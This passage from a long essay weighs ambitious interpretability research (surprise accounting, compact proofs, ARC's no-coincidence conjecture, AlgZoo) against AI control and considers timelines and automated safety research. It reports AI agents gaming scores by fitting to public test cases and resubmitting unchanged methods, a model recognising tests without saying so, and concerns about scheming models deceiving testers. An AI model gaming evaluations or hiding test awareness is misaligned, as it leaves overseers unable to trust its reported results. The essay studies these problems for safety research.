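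The examples show that studying networks can be useful long before anyone fully understands them. But most of these examples are improvements in what models can do, which sceptics such as Segerie count as a possible harm. The wider argument also relies on a very broad definition of interpretability. If any careful analysis of a network counts, we can learn little from the field's successes about whether to fund reverse-engineering or proofs.

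Potts himself says he has no success story for safety. He discusses the version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause.

He was writing in August 2025, before most of the audits described here. Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 comes close to the kind of story he wanted, since researchers used the model's activations to trace a real problem, its language switching, to faulty training data. But the problem was fairly harmless, and they found the cause with one of the least mechanistic tools.

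Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term, and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. AuditBench supports relying on behavioural testing for now. However, the evidence that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so suggests that the investment in interpretability may already be overdue.

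## What the research has taught about what counts as an explanation

Auditors can check whether an explanation is useful by acting on it, as Anthropic did when it traced the language switching in Opus 4.6 to faulty training data. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete, or which of two rival explanations is better. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says progress on its technical problems has brought "more philosophical clarity on the big picture". If so, researchers should now be able to settle some questions they could previously only argue about.

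### Surprise accounting

ARC scores explanations in bits, using a method it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a coin toss carries one bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that could easily have been different. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and the second term corresponds to the looseness of the bound. Proof length and looseness have different units, but both terms are measured in bits, so they can be added.

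ARC illustrates the method with a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each half of the circuit is a tree of seven AND or OR gates that reads the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The NOT gates seem scattered at random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every possible input.

Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible settings. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, which makes 256 bits.

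The simplest clue is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Each of the 256 outputs then carries log₂(1/0.75), about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one more bit, so the total is about 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair passes through a NOT gate, so the two values are always opposite. In later layers, either both pass through one or neither does. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between counterparts halves with each layer, from −1 in the first to −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gate is slightly more likely to output TRUE when its inputs tend to disagree, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. But describing the 15 pairs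 takes 15 bits, which offsets almost all of the gain.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this makes the bottom half the negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the final OR gate must output TRUE.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of explanation | Surprise remaining | Total (bits) |
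|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the full explanation depends on it. An algorithm that kept only observations with a large immediate benefit might have thrown it away.

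ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, making a negated copy of it as the other half, and joining the two with an OR gate, so there should be no further structure to find. For a trained network, ARC would compare the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

#### Lookup tables and memorized facts

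Surprise accounting can also be used to judge whether a lookup table explains a network. A table of the circuit's 256 outputs would take 256 bits and leave no surprise, which is no better than having no explanation. But if a network has memorized 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, a table would take about 1,000 bits. If those facts have no pattern, no shorter explanation will work, so the table is as good an explanation as anyone can find. If the network works out some of the answers from a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should score better than the table.

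Surprise accounting counts bits, like the older principle of minimum description length, but it is used to explain why a given circuit behaves as it does. Minimum description length is used to choose a model that fits some data. Applied to the circuit's inputs and outputs, it would select "always output TRUE" and discard the circuit.

The scores depend on what we consider likely by chance. ARC counts one bit for the final OR gate because it treats AND and OR as equally likely. Researchers have no agreed way to set these odds for a trained network, so two of them could score the same explanation differently.

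### Proof length as a test of explanations

Compact proofs, which use a network's structure to bound its accuracy, provide another test of an explanation. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. Wu and colleagues applied this test to rival accounts of networks that combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so a network has 14,400 pairs to combine correctly.

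One earlier team thought that each neuron helped rule out answers. A typical neuron receives an input near zero when the combined permutation moves a certain object to a certain place, such as the first object to third place. When the neuron fires, it makes the network more confident in answers that do not make that move. But the team did not establish how strongly the neuron responds to permutations that do not make the move. If its input were near zero for many of those too, the network would often be wrong.

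Another team thought the network represented permutations as matrices and multiplied them, but they did not explain how the neurons carried out the multiplication.

Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure. In the most common case, it can be pictured as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and permuting the five objects rearranges the points. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. In an idealized version of the network, the pairs' combined contributions make the right answer win by the same margin on every question, so a single run is enough to check that version.

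To turn an explanation into a proof, the researchers did the following:

1. Build an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation says.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the margin by which its right answer wins.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how much the real network could differ from it.
4. Count the questions for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

They did this for 100 trained networks. Proofs based on the first team's account certified 0 per cent accuracy every time. Proofs based on the new account certified 50.4 per cent on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. That average is misleading because the proofs certified nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others.

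The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation. For instance, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The 55 networks without such a discrepancy averaged 91.7 per cent certified accuracy. All of the networks had the properties that the earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties would not have shown which networks fit the explanation.

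Intervention tests had not revealed it either. The first team altered its networks' activations and got results consistent with its account. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not work as that account described, and the results were still consistent with it.

The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn some matrix representations of the permutations much more often than others of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit for one common representation needs 25 neurons, while a circuit for a rarer one of the same size needs 100.

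Proofs are better at confirming explanations than refuting them. The first team's observations were correct but incomplete, and Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning those observations into a proof. Such assumptions can matter a lot. ARC's heuristic explanation of the max-of-k network, the small transformer that picks the largest number in a list, roughly follows one of the published proofs but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proof's bound is.

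### The no-coincidence principle

Looking for a better explanation makes sense only if one exists. ARC expects one because of a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why, though they might never prove it.

Prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but their proof relies on strong forms of the unproven Riemann hypothesis.

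#### The computational version

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025) turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits here have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would produce an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. We would expect about 2ⁿ such cases, and the probability of none would be roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have no such cases for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

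ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has a structure that someone could point out briefly. More precisely, there is an efficient checking program V that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes V accept
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property because it checks for a good reason to expect the property, which need not be a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37 per cent chance of having the property. V must accept every such circuit that has it, but the only structure anyone can identify in these circuits is the untouched bits. Similar circuits that lack the property share that structure, so V will accept many of them too.

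Finding a suitable conjecture took several attempts. ARC first considered ordinary circuits that always output 1. But many kinds of deep random circuit give the same output for almost every input, so always outputting 1 is no great coincidence. A program could also recognize such circuits by trying a few inputs, without any explanation.

#### What would refute it

The conjecture would be false if no efficient program could perform the task, perhaps because some circuits have the property for no reason that can be stated briefly. ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks can be explained and change its research direction. Hilton, an ARC researcher, adds that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out not to be rare among random circuits.

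ARC's conjecture would be very hard to disprove. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts expect is false, though nobody has proved it. NP = coNP would also imply ARC's weaker conjecture, so disproving the weaker conjecture unconditionally would prove that NP ≠ coNP. A refutation that relied on standard cryptographic assumptions might be more realistic. ARC also suspects that a true version of the conjecture could not be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

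*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given one plausible assumption, even a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. If that assumption holds, researchers could also attack the conjecture by refuting one of the stronger versions, since that would refute the weaker one too.

One researcher's personal notes, *refuting NCP*, question ARC's intuition. They suggest that the principle is likely to hold for systems that are roughly compressible, but not in general. Trained networks may be compressible, so the principle may still hold for them.

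*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) took a step towards applying the conjecture to neural networks. A coincidence across many inputs is outrageous only if a random network's outputs on those inputs are nearly independent. But in random networks of ordinary ReLUs, the outputs for different inputs become more similar with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs only if their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Subtracting an ordinary ReLU's average, 0.399, from its output is enough to make the network's outputs nearly independent.

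For such networks, the proposed coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. If the conjecture is true, it would suggest that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, impenetrable networks may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. However, the result concerns random weights, and training might make networks easier or harder to explain.

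### AlgZoo: networks too hard to explain

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, shows how hard it is to explain a network in practice. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In the family that ARC has studied most, a network reads a list of numbers and must find the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
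|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

For the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explaining a network means estimating its accuracy mechanistically, from the weights. ARC claims full understanding only if the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. In practice, it uses an easier test that requires the estimate to be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

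The 10-parameter network passes both tests. With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The network computes a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ and uses its sign to choose between them. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, but they differ across six regions of the input space. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of around 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

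The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 for the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size
- 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions
- 22 for the two near-equalities.

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training. But checking each region would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, though ARC is less sure that it fully understands the network.

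The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons. ARC worked out that one roughly tracks the largest number so far, and another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others track the maximum with one number left out. Using these ideas, ARC designed by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained network.

But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to explain in this way, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its own design. ARC also has not dealt with the errors in its approximations, so it cannot yet turn what it knows into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It would consider it a major research breakthrough to produce an estimate that matched sampling.

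Because large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, ARC concludes that fully understanding AlgZoo's networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, and that ambitious interpretability researchers have put too little effort into slightly complex models. This seems right if full understanding is the goal. GPT-2 small, an old and modest language model, has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not fully understand. Anyone who claims to understand a large model almost certainly means some part of it.

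AlgZoo is weaker evidence against narrower claims. For example, OpenAI's account of how its sparse model closes a string concerns one behaviour, so it does not have to explain every error the network makes.

### Do these standards matter outside toy networks?

Critics can reasonably object that researchers rarely apply such standards to models that people use. ARC's worked examples of surprise accounting stop at the 32-parameter network, and the networks Wu and colleagues studied have a single hidden layer. Researchers have so far verified only narrow claims about larger models. No published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) appears to depend on any of these standards.

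Researchers who study larger models usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit by itself reproduces the full network's behaviour. Several papers from 2026 show why faithfulness alone is not enough.

#### Too many faithful circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that very different circuits can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. Its proof assumes that the output is roughly the sum of small contributions from each connection. A large network has so many combinations of connections that some will add up to almost the same total. Even 20 numbers have more than a million subsets, so two with nearly equal sums are easy to find.

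The test used to judge a circuit can also mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that freezing the rest of a network at its average activations can make a circuit seem to perform better than it should. OpenAI tested its sparse circuits this way, but the evidence comes from a different circuit in an ordinary model.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and tool would file compatible explanations. He studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Fewer than half (7,561) produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers mattered most.

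Two such statements disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, 41.1 per cent of the total, attributed the behaviour to early layers, while the next most common attributed it to late layers. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. When Mahale left circuit size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the statements still disagreed about 27 per cent of the time. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the method found some real information.

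Mahale proposes treating evidence as fit to file only if the most common statement accounts for at least a set share of the results. Even his most lenient threshold, 80 per cent, is nearly twice the share he found. This proposal is the most direct attempt to turn a standard of explanation into a rule for auditors, but it is based on one small model and one task.

#### Certifying claims about larger models

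Other work has been more encouraging. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations of selected components from one run to the other, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If it does often enough, those components are sufficient to carry the relevant information.

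The cost depends on how easily the experiments can distinguish the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If each trial provides at most D units of information about the difference, an experimenter who accepts an error probability of α needs at least

log(1/α) / D

trials on average. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300 trials. D falls with the square of the distance from the threshold for success, so a claim ten times closer to the threshold takes about a hundred times as many trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

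He and colleagues applied the method to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89 per cent of the costs fell within the range they had predicted. For example, two models both recalled facts with 100 per cent accuracy, but one used a circuit with exactly two attention heads and the other used one with exactly three.

This shows that researchers can apply explicit standards of evidence to models far larger than ARC's. But certifying that a few heads are sufficient does not explain what they compute or rule out a different mechanism on other inputs. The guarantee is also statistical, so the experiments could have missed a rare failure.

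### How much of the clarity is negative?

Much of what researchers have learned concerns the limits of their methods. He and colleagues proved that a network with feedback loops and one without them can respond identically to every input over a chosen period, so no behavioural test within that period can tell them apart, even if nobody has trained either network to deceive. This result makes an old argument for looking inside models more precise. Knowing why proofs fail also gave ARC a reason to develop heuristic explanations instead of waiting for better provers.

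This knowledge has changed practice most clearly at ARC. In 2025 it reorganized its research around doing better than random sampling, a goal ARC described as more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications. It now pays less attention to full understanding as measured by surprise accounting, which it considers harder to achieve. Surprise accounting remains a good definition of an explanation, but its inventors rarely use it to decide what to do next.

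The positive results are fewer. Wu and colleagues found a better explanation, used proofs to discover where it failed, and solved a puzzle about what networks learn. The newer standards for larger models draw less on proof-oriented research. Mahale adapted his method from psychologists who study how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, and He and colleagues built theirs on statistical tests that let an experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

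## Weighing the bet: by-products, alternatives and time remaining

To decide whether ambitious interpretability is worth the effort, we need to weigh its by-products and its chance of full success against what the same researchers could have achieved elsewhere. A year of one researcher's time does more good in ambitious work than in the best alternative if

P × V + c × S > B.

Here P is the chance that full success arrives in time only because of the extra year, and V is the value of that success. S is the value of the year's by-products, minus any harm they do, and c is their counterfactual share, the fraction that needed the ambitious programme. B is the value of spending the year on the best alternative, such as AI control.

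### A worked example

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Let V = 100, S = 4, c = 0.5 and B = 5. The by-products then contribute 2, and P has to exceed 3 per cent to make up the remaining 3. Without by-products, P would have to exceed 5 per cent.

If P is zero, the ambitious year is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 5. Even if none of the by-products would have existed otherwise, the ambitious year would be worth only 4. With c at 0.5, by-products alone would justify the year only if B fell below 2, perhaps because so many people already worked on control that one more would add little.

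Three per cent is also a lot to expect from one person's year. Suppose 50 people work for ten years and have a 10 per cent chance of success. Each of those 500 person-years adds an average of 0.02 percentage points to that chance. For P × V to reach 3, V would have to be 15,000, which is 3,000 times the value of a year on the best alternative.

If 500 people work on the alternatives for ten years, and each year of their work is worth the same, full success would have to be worth about 60 per cent as much as everything they achieve to justify the bet. Someone who expects control only to buy time could believe it is worth that much, but someone who expects control and testing to be enough probably could not, and should judge ambitious work mainly by its by-products.

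So far, the by-products have tended to be distinctive or useful, but seldom both. ARC's estimator is distinctive but does not yet work on deployed models. Natural language autoencoders are useful, though they draw little on the ambitious programme. Sparse autoencoders come closest to being both, so c × S currently looks larger for reverse-engineering than for proofs or mechanistic estimates.

### Crowding

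B is the value of adding one more person, which can be much lower than the average contribution of the people already there. The first person to attack a set of safeguards will probably find the obvious holes, so the fiftieth will have to look much harder.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Heuristic explanations* page estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers do ARC's kind of work. Its *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) page gives 30 to 60. Suppose an approach's output grows with the logarithm of its staff, so that each newcomer adds an amount inversely proportional to the number already there. With 5 people on ARC's approach and 45 on pragmatic interpretability, a newcomer would add equal value to either only if pragmatic work were nine times as valuable at the same staff size. Across the full range of both estimates, that factor could be from 3 to 60.

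These figures are rough. The review lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers under pragmatic interpretability, though neither does this research full-time. The estimates also leave out the contestants in ARC's White-Box Challenge, which began later. A very small field may benefit from growth, because researchers need colleagues who can check their work.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher calls the work on estimators "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend the method to transformers and another to study Turing machines, and it would learn something important from each case, so newcomers should not get in each other's way for some time. Other parts of the agenda are harder to share. The problem of real-world data currently requires too much background to hand to outsiders, and few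 people know both ARC's methods and the wider alignment field well enough to work on what a model should be aligned to.

### Failing for different reasons

A research programme is worth more than its average return suggests if it tends to succeed when the others fail. Full understanding would matter a great deal if control turned out not to be enough, and little otherwise.

To see how much this matters, suppose the two worlds are equally likely and full success is worth 20 in the first and 180 in the second, so V still averages 100. Let P average 2 per cent, and keep the by-products at 2 and B at 5.

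| P if control is enough | P if control fails | Average of P × V | Total with by-products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Ambitious work beats the alternative only when its successes fall mainly in the world where control fails.

There is some reason to expect that pattern. Behavioural tests mislead if a model recognizes them, but that recognition would not affect an estimate computed from the model's weights. Reverse-engineering could fail because networks are too messy to explain, which has little to do with whether a model can spot a test.

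Other causes of failure would affect every approach. For example, estimators and monitors both need somebody to say what counts as a catastrophe. The most important shared cause is probably lack of time. If control fails because models improved faster than anyone could test the safeguards, ambitious researchers will probably not have finished their work either. Ambitious work is therefore better insurance against models that deceive their testers than against a sudden jump in capability.

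The same reasoning applies to evidence about a single model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the theory is false and invalidates them all, the chance that they fail together is at least 5 per cent.

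Bowkis and co-authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry that someone will combine many such papers into an overconfident judgement. They point out that combining evidence gets easier when there are fewer pieces of it, and that at the extreme a single experiment would settle the matter. Proof-grade understanding would come close to that extreme, if anyone could state "is not scheming" formally. Partial interpretability would be one more piece of evidence to combine, though it would at least rely on different assumptions from a behavioural test.

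Diversity is also possible within interpretability. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing.

### How much time is left

Time affects P most directly, since success that comes too late is worth little, but it also affects the by-products, though less severely. Sparse autoencoders, for example, went from a well-known paper in 2023 to use in a pre-release audit two years later. By-products that develop that quickly could help even if powerful AI arrived within a few years.

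B depends on how closely future systems resemble today's. The Google DeepMind team expects that if dangerous AI comes soon, it will be fairly similar to current language models, so safeguards designed for current models should still be useful. Over 25 years, most of those safeguards would probably become obsolete. The next table again uses invented numbers, with V = 100, to show how these effects could combine.

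| Time left | P | P × V | c × S | B | Advantage of ambitious work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | −4.9 |
| 10 years | 2% | 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 25 years | 4% | 4 | 3 | 4 | +3 |

If the three cases are equally likely, the alternative is better by about 1 on average. If the 25-year case has a 60 per cent chance and the other two have 20 per cent each, ambitious work is better.

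A field can prepare for more than one case. Wiblin reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks broad uncertainty about timelines calls for a balanced portfolio of approaches. Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

#### What researchers assume

The Google DeepMind team bases its case for pragmatic work partly on the premise that AGI timelines are plausibly fairly short. A commenter on Gao's essay who defends ambitious work says timelines are plausibly longer than a few years. Both claims could be true, and the two sides differ more over what counts as promising. The team wants results that researchers can test on today's models, while the commenter would call an agenda promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour", and thinks such research might feel very limited now.

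Another commenter wants the field to return to one-layer models and understand them fully before moving on to two layers, then four. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, so reaching it would take seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling a year. The field has moved far more slowly than that so far.

People who have worked at ARC disagree about its prospects. An ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress there in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since starting as an intern in 2022. The same year, David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC for just over a year, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical. Faster progress supports a higher P, but it is weak evidence of how much work remains. The *Mike's-Eye View* predicts that it will be years before ARC can test its ideas about what to align a model to.

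Dario Amodei was more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the start of his 5-to-10-year range. Proof-grade understanding would presumably take longer still, because it requires much more than a diagnostic scan.

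#### The forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 cover several decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is at the short end of the forecasts. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that he sees a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the first general AI system in October 2032.

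*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a demanding definition of AGI: a system that outperforms very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

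If full understanding needed ten more years, researchers would finish in 2036. The chance of having that long is below 50 per cent on the Metaculus forecast and above 60 per cent on the expert forecast. If the work had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding given enough time, its overall chance would be below 5 per cent on the first forecast and above 6 per cent on the second.

Disagreement about whether full understanding is possible at all can matter much more. A sceptic might give the work a 0.1 per cent chance even with ten years, which would lower P a hundredfold. Dates become decisive for people confident in something like Clark's forecast, because they expect human researchers to have little time to finish, though they also expect a great deal of AI labour.

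### What automated research would change

AI systems that do research could greatly shorten ten years of work. They could also repeat today's human work so easily that it no longer matters who did it first. Which effect is larger depends partly on what these systems can do without close supervision.

#### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to train bad behaviour out of small language models. Each team of five agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They then tried to improve the score for up to 48 hours.

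On each benchmark, the program measured

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

It took the geometric mean of the results, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and it didn't allow the agents to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten problems, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help.

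The comparison favored the agents. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150. Even if people were much better than this study suggests, they would struggle to compete at those prices on problems with good benchmarks.

Another experiment was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten problems, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimizing for that audit, so the result is weaker evidence of how the Opus model behaves elsewhere.

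This evidence lowers B for people whose best alternative is finding training fixes for well-understood problems, but much less for people who could design new safeguards or investigate failures that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark, and suggest developing ways to estimate very rare risks accurately enough for agents to train against them. ARC is trying to develop such methods, so a working estimator could also make automated safety research more useful.

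The agents also did little to diversify the field. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is the dominant approach in the literature. For power seeking, 95 per cent used the same general kind of training. If AI agents mostly extend the largest existing literatures, a person who develops a neglected approach adds something that the agents do not.

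#### A contest entry by language models

ARC's White-Box Challenge is a smaller example from ambitious research itself. One Phase 1 contestant had language models do almost all the work, including the research, ideas and experiments. The models rewrote and improved ARC's published algorithm. They also left a list of 69 rejected ideas, with measurements showing why each had failed.

They also tested carefully whether the method's error would keep falling as it used more samples. They fitted three possible trends to the first three measurements and recorded a prediction from each before making the fourth. The fourth measurement ruled out the two trends in which the error would eventually stop falling.

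But the contestant had to watch the models for cheating. When the score suddenly improved, a second model found that the first had fitted the method to the public test cases. Another model later began generating its own test cases, which the contestant banned from evaluation. Three of the programs that summarized experiments contained a statistical mistake that reversed at least one verdict.

The contestant tried to use the models to create lessons about the work, then decided this would not be fruitful. ARC could still use a good estimator that its owner did not understand, but researchers who want people to understand networks would find that much less satisfying.

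Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

#### Which goals can machines check?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success (proving a mathematical result, for example), from fuzzy ones, which do not. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an agent to satisfy human reviewers will then teach it to make mistakes that reviewers miss.

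Every approach to safety combines both kinds of task.

| Approach | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | Validity, length and tightness of the bound | Whether the formal property is the one that matters |
| Mechanistic estimates | Error on cases where heavy sampling gives the right answer | Whether the method is mechanistic, and whether it works for events too rare to sample |
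| Full reverse-engineering | Whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour, and whether descriptions predict activations | Whether anything important is missing |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Performance on a proxy task | Whether the proxy still tracks the real goal |
| AI control | How often a test attacker defeats the safeguards | Whether a real model would attack more skilfully |

Compact proofs have the goal that is easiest to check. Language models sometimes write convincing but false proofs, which a proof checker can reject if they are fully formal. ARC's estimators are also easy to score, although its contest shows how a model can improve a score without producing the kind of method ARC wants.

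*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a May 2026 post, rates the quality of feedback in each field out of five. Mechanistic interpretability gets 5, control 3, evaluations 2 and theoretical alignment 1. The author, who was moving into AI safety, calls the ratings rough. Interpretability rates highly mainly because the effects of methods such as steering and probing are easy to measure, though the author expects new methods to need some human insight. The rating for theoretical alignment refers to questions about human values, which are much harder to check than ARC's mathematics.

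#### Shortcut or redundancy?

If machines can check the results, AI labour could raise the chance of full success. But it could also reduce the value of doing the same work now. If AI makes research ten times faster from 2029, three years of human work would then take less than four months to repeat. Someone who spends the three years before that explaining small networks one by one may save future researchers less than four months.

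Work that AI cannot easily repeat would keep more of its value. A good definition of "mechanistic", for example, would give AI researchers a goal, while a bad one could send thousands of them in the wrong direction. This favours developing definitions and tests over applying existing methods to more networks.

It also matters whether AI speeds up capabilities or safety research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because it has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the question and warns that the model behind the forecast is very uncertain. If the forecast is right, AI will reduce the time left for interpretability research before it speeds up that research much.

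The AI safety researcher David Africa considers how far AI could automate research by mid-2027. In his middle scenario, AI can work alone for about a week and take over open-ended experiments, but it cannot complete a full cycle of research. People would still choose the questions and judge the answers, which are the parts of ambitious research that AI currently does least reliably. In his fastest scenario, researchers mostly manage AI systems.

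### What a slower pace would change

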